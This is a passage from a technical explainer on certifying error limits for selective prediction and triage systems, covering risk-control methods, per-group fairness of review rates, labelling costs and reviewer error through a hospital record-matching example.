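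The auditor still pays for a long list of choices, because it takes more data to rule them all out. When the rule may accept up to *K* separate intervals of scores, the number of labelled cases needed grows roughly in proportion to

*K* × (1 − coverage) ÷ (coverage × gap²)

where the gap is how far the true error exceeds the limit. A claim about high coverage is therefore cheaper to refute. In the paper's simulations with four intervals, the part of the cost due to the choice of rule was 4.4 times smaller at 90% coverage than at 50%.

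### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, combined the exact bound with a fast search. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, sets one cutoff on a classifier's confidence:

1. Sort the *m* labelled cases by confidence.
2. Put the cutoff in the middle and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the exact upper bound on their error rate, using δ divided by the number of rounds.
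4. If the bound is below the limit, try a looser cutoff, halfway through the remaining looser ones. Otherwise try a stricter one in the same way.
5. Stop after log₂(*m*) rounds, rounded up, and return the last cutoff with its bound.

With 10,000 cases this takes 14 rounds, so the correction divides δ by 14 rather than 10,000. The guarantee holds with high probability, meaning that at most a share δ of the samples the operator might have drawn should lead to a cutoff whose true error exceeds the bound. The proof sketch treats the cutoffs as fixed, although each depends on the results of earlier rounds. A stricter user would correct for every cutoff the search could have reached.

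Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set δ to 0.1%, chose the cutoff using about 5,000 photographs, and tested it on another 5,000.

| Error limit | Coverage on test photographs | Error on test photographs | Bound in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% |

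The test errors are all within the limits, but the printed bounds look too low. In the first row, the cutoff came from about 31 errors in 3,911 photographs, for which the paper's equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the printed 0.99%. The other two printed bounds are also lower than the equation gives. The experiment shows that the cutoffs worked on one test set, but it doesn't support a 99.9% guarantee at those limits.

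### Testing cutoffs in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of cutoffs as a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that a candidate's error is above the limit, then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error were exactly at the limit. For F this probability is 24%, far too high to rule out an error above the limit. For right-or-wrong decisions, requiring a probability of at most 5% is the same as requiring a 95% Clopper-Pearson bound within the limit.

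The user can correct for the number of candidates with Bonferroni, or avoid the correction by testing in a fixed order. The second method starts with the strictest cutoff, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the hospital labels more high-scoring pairs and gets these results:

| Upper cutoff | Labelled pairs above it | False merges | Measured error | 95% upper bound |
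|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 400 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.96 | 1,300 | 21 | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The first three pass a 2% limit and the fourth fails, so the hospital uses 0.98. Tuning on measured error alone would have given 0.96. A Bonferroni correction for four candidates would have given 0.99, because the corrected bound for 0.98 is 2.2%.

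Testing several cutoffs at the full 5% is safe because of the order in which they are tested. The first cutoff in the sequence whose true error exceeds the limit doesn't depend on the labelled sample. The hospital can end up with a bad cutoff only if that cutoff passes its test, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

The hospital must choose the order in which it tests the cutoffs before it looks at the labels, and an unlucky start can end the test too early. The strictest cutoffs often have too few cases above them to pass. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out cutoffs with fewer than 25 accepted cases. That minimum suited their loose error limit of 15%, but with a 2% limit, the hospital should start with a cutoff that has at least several hundred labelled pairs above it. It can also start at several points in the sequence if it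 divides the 5% among them.

*Learn then Test* also handles several limits at once. A combination of cutoffs passes only if it passes the test for every limit, and this needs no further correction. When two cutoffs have to move together, there is no obvious order from strict to loose, so *Learn then Test* suggests learning an order from a separate part of the data. The hospital can avoid this step by testing its upper and lower cutoffs in two separate sequences, at 2.5% each.

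### Guarantees that hold on average

The guarantees so far hold with high probability for the cutoffs the hospital actually gets. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a weaker guarantee that the error stays within the limit on average over all the samples the hospital might have drawn. This requires the labelled and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. Cases drawn at random from one population meet this condition.

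The rule is to pretend that there is one more labelled case and that the software gets it wrong. For missed matches, the hospital picks the highest lower cutoff at which

(missed matches + 1) ÷ (true matches + 1) ≤ limit

With 1,166 true matches and a 1% limit, the software can miss up to 10 of them. The next table compares this method with the others, assuming that no two pairs have the same score. The last column shows how often the hospital would get a cutoff whose true missed-match rate is above 1%.

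| Method | Misses allowed in 1,166 matches | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate at most 1% | 11 | 50% |
| Conformal risk control | 10 | 38% |
| 95% upper bound at most 1% | 5 | 2.5% |

Conformal risk control keeps the average true missed-match rate within the limit, as intended, at 0.94%. But a hospital sets its cutoffs once and uses them for months, and a 38% chance of exceeding the limit is probably more risk than it meant to accept. Controlling the average makes more sense for an operator who sets cutoffs repeatedly, for instance at hundreds of sites.

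The paper's results show this spread. In one experiment, software marked growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so more than 40% of the splits probably exceeded the limit.

### Why pooled error doesn't fit

Conformal risk control requires each case's loss to stay the same or fall as the cutoffs become stricter. The missed-match rate meets this condition because the software can't miss a match it sends to staff. Pooled error doesn't meet it, because it is a ratio that can rise when correct decisions go to staff, as it did slightly with range F.

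*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) avoids the ratio by giving each case a number and adding the numbers up. With a 2% limit, a wrong automatic decision counts as 0.98, a correct one as −0.02 and a reviewed case as 0. Pooled error is within the limit if the total is zero or less. The hospital's 82% policy has 88 errors and 8,112 correct decisions, so its total is 88 × 0.98 − 8,112 × 0.02 = −76. This makes the calculation easier, but the original problem remains, because sending a correct decision to staff raises its number from −0.02 to 0.

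*Conformal Risk Control* includes a proof that, if the problem is ignored, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value for some losses of this kind. The paper's remedy is to replace each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the current cutoff or any stricter one. This remedy is useless for pooled error. Every case goes to staff at the strictest cutoff, so correct decisions no longer count in the software's favour, and the remedy allows only the cutoff that automates nothing.

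Other remedies adjust the average loss instead of each case's loss. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration* does this, but its guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a finite-sample result in which the possible excess over the error limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate cutoffs.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) shows that the excess depends on how far the chosen cutoff moves when one labelled case is removed. If the score ranks cases well, the cutoff hardly moves and the excess is small. Angelopoulos estimates the excess by redrawing the sample many times, then subtracts this estimate from the error limit before setting the cutoff.

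In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Over 100 redraws, accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative because its guarantee is stronger, and its results varied more between redraws. The correction has no guarantee yet, because nobody has proved that redrawing the sample estimates the excess reliably.

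*Selective Conformal Risk Control*, from December 2025, avoids pooled error by working in two stages. The first sets a cutoff that keeps coverage above a chosen minimum. The second gives each accepted case a set of possible answers and enlarges the sets until few enough omit the right one. Conformal risk control applies because the loss never rises as the sets grow.

The paper describes two versions of the method. One recalculates the coverage cutoff for every new case, and its guarantee holds on average. The other sets the cutoff once, which is more practical. The paper states that this second version's guarantee holds with high probability, but the proof relies on a result that holds only on average, so it is safer to assume the same of the guarantee.

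On CIFAR-10, with a minimum coverage of 70% and an error limit of 10%, the second version's sets left out the right answer about 9.6% of the time and contained about 2.4 answers on average. Such sets are useful when there are many possible diagnoses, but they do little for record matching, where a two-answer set contains both "match" and "no match" and someone still has to decide.

Two other methods from this line of work are closer to what a triage operator needs. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify an upper bound on error together with lower bounds on coverage and usefulness, for a pair of thresholds chosen from a grid. If the minimum coverage drops to a quarter of its value, their margin for error doubles, while that of an older method based on Hoeffding's inequality grows fourfold. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*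 describes a medical method that acts on confident predictions while keeping errors within a budget, such as 5%. For the remaining patients, it gives doctors a list of possible conditions that includes the right one at a chosen rate.

### How often tuned cutoffs exceed their limits

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often cutoffs fail with and without a guarantee. They compared tuning on the measured error with tuning on three upper bounds on the error: Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson and a "betting" bound. The betting bound rules out a proposed error rate if an imaginary gambler betting against it would have won too much. It also works for losses that aren't simply right or wrong. All three bounds used a Bonferroni correction and a δ of 10%, so the guarantee allowed up to 10% of trials to exceed the limit.

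In the first experiment, they generated artificial scores, set a cutoff on 200 labelled cases and tested it on 5,000 others. They repeated this 100 times for each setting. The table shows the results when 10% of all cases would be errors if accepted. Each cell gives the average coverage, followed by the share of trials that exceeded the error limit.

| Method | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
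| Measured error only | 84.7%, 49% | 98.2%, 9% | 99.4%, 0% |
| Hoeffding | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 76.2%, 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.8%, 0% | 54.5%, 0% | 98.7%, 0% |
| Betting | 0.8%, 0% | 49.4%, 0% | 96.9%, 0% |

The 20% limit is easy to meet here, since accepting every case would produce only 10% errors. On harder data, where accepting every case would produce 30% or 50% errors, tuning the cutoffs on measured error broke the 5% limit in 73% and 70% of trials, respectively.

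The Hoeffding bound certified nothing in eight of the nine settings. Even with no errors, it needs 380 accepted cases to certify a 10% limit and 1,520 to certify a 5% limit, and only 200 were available. Clopper-Pearson needs 73 and 149. (The match with the hospital's 149 is a coincidence, because Zhou and Wang had a looser limit and corrected for 200 cutoffs.) But 200 cases were too few even for Clopper-Pearson and the betting bound at the 5% limit, where they certified almost nothing, with coverage of at most 0.8%.

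None of the 2,700 certified trials on artificial data exceeded its error limit, although the guarantee allowed 10% of them to do so. The Bonferroni correction was therefore stricter than necessary. Testing in a fixed order would probably have certified more coverage.

Zhou and Wang found the same pattern with real data, using one program to detect faulty machines by sound and another to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. With random splits, tuning on measured error exceeded the limit in 20–68% of trials on machine sounds and 34–52% on images, compared with 0–2% for the certified methods. The sound program performed so poorly that the certified methods automated almost nothing at limits up to 20%. For images, Clopper-Pearson automated 10% of cases at a 20% limit and 72% at a 40% limit.

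The guarantees failed when the test cases came from new groups. Zhou and Wang made six artificial groups that differed in difficulty and in their share of errors, set the cutoffs on three and tested them on the other three. With the Clopper-Pearson and betting cutoffs, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9–30% of trials (27% for Clopper-Pearson at a 10% limit), compared with at most 1% when they mixed all six groups at random. The bound is still mathematically correct, but it assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, and the cases from new groups weren't.

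A few difficult groups caused nearly all the failures. The image program had trouble with three of the seven image generators. At a 20% limit, Clopper-Pearson never failed when at most one of these three was among the new generators. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. For machine sounds at a 40% limit, it failed in 63% of the trials with valves among the new machines and in none of the other trials.

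As a remedy, Zhou and Wang calculated a cutoff for each known group and used the strictest one everywhere. On the artificial groups at a 10% limit, this reduced Clopper-Pearson's failure rate from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method doesn't guarantee anything about new groups, and it needs a separate labelled sample for each known group.

A clinic that joins the hospital after the cutoffs are set is a new group. Its records might be easier or harder to match than the old ones, so no bound calculated on the old pairs covers them.

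### Language models as judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied fixed-order testing to language models that judge which of two texts is better. Developers use such judges because asking people to compare a million pairs would be impractical. The error rate is how often the judge disagrees with most human annotators.

A cheap model judges each comparison first. If its confidence is above a cutoff, the system keeps its answer. Otherwise, the system passes the comparison to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no answer. Jung and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each model with the exact bound, starting at the strictest cutoff and stopping at the first failure. They used 500 labelled comparisons and a δ of 10%, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

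| Data and target | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, trusting its own probabilities | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | GPT-4, tuned on measured error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Jung and colleagues | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, trusting its own probabilities | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | GPT-4, tuned on measured error | 60.9% | 54.4% |
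| | Jung and colleagues | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Tuning on the measured error met the target about half the time, as we'd expect when the measured error is right at the limit. The certified method met it in about 91% of runs, close to the 90% it guarantees, so it lost little coverage by being stricter than necessary.

For chatbot answers, it even had higher coverage than the uncorrected method. The gain must come from using three models and a better confidence score, since the bound makes the test stricter and can only lower coverage. The score is computed by showing a model examples of human preferences, having it imitate several annotators, and averaging the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its ROC area from 0.64 to 0.72.

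The comparisons the system abstained on were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on these, compared with 90.2% on the ones it judged. People who review these cases will therefore disagree more often than usual.

Jung and colleagues also tested the method on new groups by setting the cutoffs on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. These results are much better than Zhou and Wang's, probably because the chatbots were divided at random and no group was much harder to judge than the rest.

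## Making the limit hold in every group

An error limit that holds for all the hospital's pairs together may not hold for every group of patients. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs involve patients with two surnames, and some clinics record only one of the surnames. The table shows two ways the 82% policy's 8,200 automatic decisions and 88 errors could be divided between these patients and everyone else.

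| Software | Patients | Pairs | Automatic decisions | Errors | Pooled error | Sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident about two surnames | One surname | 9,000 | 7,400 | 64 | 0.9% | 18% |
| | Two surnames | 1,000 | 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Unsure about two surnames | One surname | 9,000 | 7,800 | 84 | 1.1% | 13% |
| | Two surnames | 1,000 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 60% |

The pooled error is 1.07% with either software, well within a 2% limit. The overconfident software breaks that limit for patients with two surnames. The unsure software meets it for everyone, but staff have to check 60% of the pairs from one group and 13% from the other. Review also has drawbacks for the people concerned. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that loan applicants sent to manual review wait longer, and that their outcome depends more on which loan officer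 they get.

A group's cases can go to review more often because they are harder, even when the score isn't faulty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes software that predicts how school students will perform and abstains on about 20% of cases. It abstained about equally often for each gender (19–22%), but more often in Years 9–11 (22–29%) than in Years 5–8 (15–18%). The paper attributes the age difference to the difficulty of the cases and doesn't treat it as unfair.

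Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that all groups have the same review rate at every cutoff only if the score is statistically independent of group. If records with two surnames are harder to match, a score that reflects this will send a larger share of them to staff than of other records.

### When more review widens the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that extra review does not necessarily help the worst-served group most, even though that group has the most errors to catch. They tested ordinary classifiers on five datasets, and average accuracy rose reliably on all of them as the classifiers abstained more. The table shows what happened in the lowest-accuracy group, according to the researchers' summary for the Stanford AI Lab.

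| Dataset | Task | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Land birds or water birds | Sometimes rose, by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Same as Waterbirds |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Same as Waterbirds |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate logically | Rose slowly, but stayed below 80% until coverage was very low |

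(The 10-point ceiling leaves out very low coverages, where the results were noisy.)

In the X-ray data, most patients with fluid already had a chest drain, so a classifier could do well by looking for the drain. It then tended to miss fluid in patients without one. Abstaining barely improved accuracy for these patients, who most need the diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

Jones and colleagues explain this by the shape of each group's scores. Each decision gets a number equal to its confidence, with a minus sign if the decision is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence of *t* removes everything between −*t* and *t*, leaving confident correct decisions on the right and confident mistakes on the left. If a group's numbers form a bell curve centred above zero, the right tail makes up a growing share of the remaining decisions as *t* rises, so accuracy improves. If the centre is below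 zero, the left tail's share grows and accuracy falls.

For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of *t* = 1, the effect on three groups would be:

| Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|
| 84% | 96% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |

Accuracy rises by 12 points in the first group and only 8 in the second, so the gap between them widens. It falls in the third group, which starts below 50%. Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy rises or falls in this way for a broad family of curves.

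Their best remedy was to train a classifier that is about equally accurate in every group before it abstains. Abstaining then improved accuracy at roughly the same rate in each group. But this training method requires the relevant groups to be specified in advance and every training case to be labeled with its group.

Sahoo and colleagues partly replicated these results in November 2026 with three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They set each cutoff to keep about 80% of images. On Waterbirds, the usual confidence score, the best answer's lead over the runner-up, left one group's coverage 13–22 percentage points below the overall figure. They also compared each group's error with its error under a neutral rule, which abstains without regard to group but has the same coverage and overall error. The worst group did clearly worse than under the neutral rule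 in five of six tests, including one where its error was 28.1% instead of 22.7%.

Scoring images by the best answer's raw value alone cut the coverage gap to 4–6 points but raised overall error by 1.5–2.3 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, the worst group did not do clearly worse than the neutral rule with either score. Switching to the raw value there narrowed the coverage gap by at most 4.3 points and raised the worst group's error by 5.4–6.6 points. For one model, adding random noise to the usual score would have done at least as well on both coverage gap and overall error. Enough noise always evens out review rates, because it makes the score useless, so any score that looks fairer should have to do better than added noise.

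### A stricter cutoff for everyone, or for one group

Suppose most of the overconfident software's mistakes on two-surname patients fall in range B, where scores run from 0.02 to 0.10. It rejects 160 of these patients' pairs in that range, and 22 of the 160 (14%) are matches. Among other patients, 58 of 1,840 pairs in range B (3%) are matches. The hospital can send staff all the pairs in range B, or only the 160 from two-surname patients.

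| Pairs in range B sent to staff | Extra reviews | Coverage | Error, two surnames | Review rate, two surnames | Review rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82% | 3.0% | 20% | 18% |
| All | 2,000 | 62% | 0.3% | 36% | 38% |
| Two surnames only | 160 | 80% | 0.3% | 36% | 18% |

Using a stricter cutoff for everyone treats the groups alike but requires more than twelve times as many reviews. A separate cutoff fixes the error rate with fewer reviews, but makes one group's review rate twice the other's. A stricter common cutoff can also fail to help, as it did on CelebA. When Zhou and Wang applied the strictest group's cutoff to everyone, it did work, but it left only 2% of cases automated.

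Separate cutoffs can sometimes increase coverage. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 read 13,859 values from 800 receipts and got 49% of them right. Gurram sorted the values into three groups by how clearly each could be located on the page. With a 10% error limit and a simple confidence score, separate cutoffs certified 17% of values, compared with 9–10% for a single cutoff, because the groups contained information that the score didn't capture.

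On a set of forms where 68% of values were right, the single cutoff did better than separate cutoffs, at 28% compared with 15%, because splitting the data left too few labels in each group. Separate cutoffs also gave no improvement on the receipts once Gurram trained a better score that used the location information directly.

Gurram's proof that separate cutoffs can't lower coverage when the score is uninformative within each group overlooks that safe groups can offset risky ones. Suppose the software makes no errors on half of all cases and a 20% error rate on the other half, and the score doesn't distinguish between cases within either half. The software can decide every case under a pooled limit of 10%, but only those in the safe half if the limit applies to each half separately.

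When groups are small, an operator can fall back on a larger group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arranged multiple-choice questions in a tree, with narrow groups such as one subject at one difficulty level at the bottom. Their system tries the narrowest group's cutoff first. If that group has no certified cutoff, or the answer's confidence is too low to pass it, the system tries the next group up.

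With a single cutoff, the error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. With the tree, the error never exceeded it in 500 trials for two of three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22–37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of the two abstained on every question, and the other still exceeded the limit slightly in its worst group.

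The fallback weakens the protection for small groups. An answer that fails its own group's cutoff can still pass the larger group's, whose guarantee covers only the average error across many kinds of question. A small group's total error can therefore exceed the limit even if every certificate in the tree is correct. Salem and colleagues also allow groups with as few as 30 labelled examples, which is barely enough. Certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 29 automatic decisions with no errors, even before correcting for testing several groups.

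### Making a score mean the same in every group

The hospital's overconfident software was poorly calibrated, because a score in range B meant a 14% chance of a match for two-surname patients and 3% for the other group. If the hospital recalibrates the scores for two-surname patients, those 160 pairs will score about 0.14 and go to staff under the existing cutoff of 0.10. A separate cutoff on the old scores would have the same effect. Both methods require labelled pairs from each group.

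A developer can also build the requirement into training. Lee et al. (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that abstaining improves performance in every group if the classifier meets a condition called sufficiency. Sufficiency means that once we know the score, also knowing the group doesn't help us predict the right answer. They added a penalty to the training objective that pushes a classifier towards this condition and tested it on four datasets, including CelebA and chest X-rays. A hospital that buys finished software usually can't retrain it, so it has to recalibrate the scores or change the cutoffs.

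Calibration within groups still doesn't guarantee that each group meets the limit. Suppose the hospital accepts every merge scored above 0.90, and the scores are calibrated in every group. One group has 90 merges in range F, where 1% are false, and 10 in range E, where 6% are false, so its error rate is 1.5%. Another group has 10 merges in F and 90 in E, so its error rate is 5.5%. Gurram offers a proof that the two rates would be equal, but overlooks that groups can have different mixes of scores above the cutoff.

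If the scores are accurate within each group, cutoffs of 0.02 and 0.98 keep every group within a 2% error limit, because they limit the risk of each decision and not just the average. This also protects smaller groups that nobody checked, as long as the scores are accurate for them too. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing abstention methods for checking only broad groups, which can hide differences between narrower ones.

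### Should a cutoff depend on who someone is?

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) sets out the main objections to group-specific cutoffs. Such cutoffs treat two people with the same score differently, and if the scores are equally well calibrated in each group, the cutoffs lower accuracy for at least one group. According to the paper, some policy goals, such as widening access to education or jobs, may justify using them anyway.

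These objections are strong when a score means the same for everyone. They are much weaker in the hospital's case, where two pairs with the same score can have very different chances of matching. Treating such pairs alike would mean knowingly accepting more mistakes for patients with two surnames.

Requiring equal error rates across groups, instead of setting a maximum for each, can have perverse results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that if the share of correct predictions must be equal across groups, the best rule for predicting reoffending can be to release the *highest*-risk defendants in one group. This lowers that group's share of correct predictions to match the other's. A maximum error rate for each group creates no incentive to do this.

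An operator could also misuse separate cutoffs. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions might deliberately abstain on people they would rather not serve and blame the model's uncertainty. Publishing each group's review rate and error rate makes this easier to detect.

UK law creates risks whether or not the cutoffs differ between groups. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues analysed systems that withhold uncertain predictions from the person making the decision, as a triage system might do for cases in its review band. They argue that sending one group more often to manual review, which is slower and less consistent, is such a disadvantage. The case for indirect discrimination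 is stronger when the operator could have fixed the problem by recalibrating.

To defend a common cutoff, the operator would have to show why less discriminatory alternatives would be inadequate. The alternatives Sargeant and colleagues list include group-specific cutoffs, recalibration and showing the prediction with a warning. But a cutoff that explicitly depends on race or sex could be *direct* discrimination if it treats someone less favourably, and the Act allows almost no justification for that. A UK operator should probably try recalibration first, preferably using features such as the number of recorded surnames instead of ethnicity, and take legal advice on either option.

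British public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased.

### The price in labelled cases

Verifying a separate limit for each group takes many labelled decisions. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how likely a group is to pass the exact binomial test if its true error rate is *r*. The calculation uses the error limit *L*, the number *n* of labelled automatic decisions in the group, the number of groups *J*, and the allowed chance δ of certifying any group whose true error rate is over the limit.

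1. Divide δ equally, so each group gets δ ÷ *J*.
2. Find *k*, the largest number of errors in *n* cases for which the exact upper bound, calculated with that share of δ, is still within *L*.
3. Calculate the chance that a group with error rate *r* has *k* or fewer errors:

chance of passing = Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) × *r*^*j* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *j*)

For a group with 179 labelled decisions, a 10% limit and a δ of 5%, *k* is 11. If the group's true error rate is 5%, it passes about 81% of the time. If the true rate is 9%, which is within the limit, it passes only 11% of the time.

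The next table shows how many labelled automatic decisions each group needs for an 80% chance of passing.

| Groups | True error rate | Labelled decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of labels each group needs grows slowly as groups are added, because the chance that a bad group passes shrinks exponentially as its sample grows. It grows quickly as the true error rate approaches the limit, because the sample needed to detect a gap between them is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that gap. With a 10% limit, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% shrinks the gap from 5 points to 1, so each group needs at least 25 times as many labels. For fifty groups, the total rises from 22,500 labels to about 670,000.

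The 80% chance of passing applies to each group separately. Even if all fifty groups are truly within the limit, about ten will fail, and staff will review their cases until the operator labels more cases.

A small group may not have enough cases to label. The hospital needed about 1,000 labelled merges to have a 79% chance of certifying a 2% limit when the true error rate was 1%. If two-surname patients account for 20 of the 200 pairs in range F, the hospital would need about 500,000 candidate pairs to find 1,000 merges in that group.

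The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Gurram found that values on the same receipt tend to be wrong together, so a sample gave only about as much information as an independent sample half its size. Several pairs involving one patient could have the same effect, and the hospital might then need twice as many labels.

Priye and colleagues measured how much separate limits reduced automation on four tasks, using one model per task. The table shows the share of cases the software could decide automatically with a 10% error limit.

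| Task | Groups | One limit for all cases | A limit for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking toxic comments | 5 | 97% | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 | 52% | 46% |
| Recommending films | 18 | 32% | 4% |
| Choosing software tools for a task | 4 | 17% | 9% |

Coverage doesn't always fall steadily as the number of groups grows. With a 20% error limit, splitting the films into two groups raised coverage from 65% to 79%, because each group could have a cutoff that suited it. Splitting them into all 18 genres lowered coverage to 47%.

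### Merging groups

An operator can use fewer labels by merging groups and certifying each merged group as one. Priye and colleagues looked for the mergers that would allow the most automatic decisions. They ranked groups by estimated reliability, considered merging only neighbours in that ranking, and used an algorithm that finds the best way to divide the ranking into merged groups without trying every possibility.

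In simulations where the algorithm was given the true error rates, coverage was 15.7 percentage points higher on average than with a simple rule that gives each merged group a similar number of cases. When the algorithm estimated the error rates from labelled data, the gain shrank to 0.5 points. It tended to select mergers that looked good by chance, which also happens when searching for cutoffs.

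Proposing several divisions on one part of the data and choosing among them on another raised the average gain to 6.0 points. But the median gain was 0.15 points, so most of the benefit came from a minority of cases. The average gain over merging groups in random order was 2.1 points, and the median was zero. Choosing on fresh data seems to matter more than how the groups are merged.

After a merger, the certificate also applies only to the combined group's error rate, not to each original group's. If a group with a 3% error rate merges with an equally large one at 1%, the combined group can meet a 2% limit while the first group stays above it. Priye and colleagues therefore say that operators should keep legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate, or decide in advance which mergers they will allow.

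In a test on voice-assistant requests from 18 named categories, such as music or email, forbidding mergers across categories lowered coverage by 17–25 percentage points. Even with the best method tested, on average fewer than six of the 18 categories had any certified automatic decisions.

### Sharing out the allowed chance of failure

Dividing δ equally among the groups is simple, but the guarantee holds for any shares that add up to no more than δ. The hospital can therefore move part of the share from a group that would pass easily to one that is close to passing. For example, with a 10% limit, two groups and a δ of 5%, an equal split gives each group 2.5%, and each needs at least 36 error-free decisions to pass. If the hospital gives the larger group 1% and the smaller one 4%, the larger group needs at least 44 and the smaller one 31.

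The operator must fix the shares before looking at the test labels, or a group could get a larger share because of lucky results. In Priye and colleagues' simulations, the best shares raised coverage by 3.8 percentage points on average when the true error rates were known. With shares based on a separate sample of labelled cases, the gain was 1.1 points, and coverage improved in 68% of simulations. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated error rates increased these figures to 1.4 points and 74%.

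These shares maximise total coverage, so they can favour large groups over small ones that are unlikely to pass. A hospital that wants to shorten the wait for patients with two surnames could give their group a larger share and accept somewhat lower coverage overall.

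## The review band: reviewer error, workload and the law

Staff make mistakes too. If they misjudge 10% of the 1,800 pairs that the 82% policy sends them, they add 180 errors to the software's 88. The total is 268 errors, two thirds of them made by staff. That is 2.7% of all pairs, still much lower than the 5.1% the hospital would get with no review.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the software would be wrong on a share *m* of the pairs in some range, and reviewers on a share *h*. Sending *n* of these pairs to reviewers changes the number of errors by *n* × (*h* − *m*). The break-even reviewer error rate for each range is therefore *m*, and review reduces errors only if *h* is lower.

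| Range | Pairs | Software's errors | Break-even reviewer error | Reviewers' errors at 4% | Reviewers' errors at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 240 | 600 |
| B | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 80 | 200 |
| C | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 40 | 100 |
| D | 500 | 150 | 30% | 20 | 50 |
| E | 300 | 18 | 6% | 12 | 30 |
| F | 200 | 2 | 1% | 8 | 20 |

If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, review reduces errors only in C and D. In E, they would make 30 errors, while the software would make 18. But the hospital can't automate E, because 4% of its automatic merges would then be false, twice the limit. The limit applies only to automatic merges, so meeting it can make the whole system less accurate.

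The software and the reviewers make different kinds of errors in E, though. All 18 of the software's errors are false merges. If reviewers misjudge matches and non-matches equally often, their 30 errors are about 28 missed matches and 2 false merges. At the hospital's prices, a false merge costs as much as 50 reviews and a missed match as much as 10, so accepting all of E costs as much as 900 reviews. Reviewing it costs 672 (300 for the reviews, 282 for the missed matches and 90 for the false merges), so review is still worth paying for even though it adds errors.

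With prices, the break-even becomes:

break-even reviewer error = (cost of the cheaper automatic answer − cost of the reviews) ÷ (cost of rejecting all + cost of accepting all)

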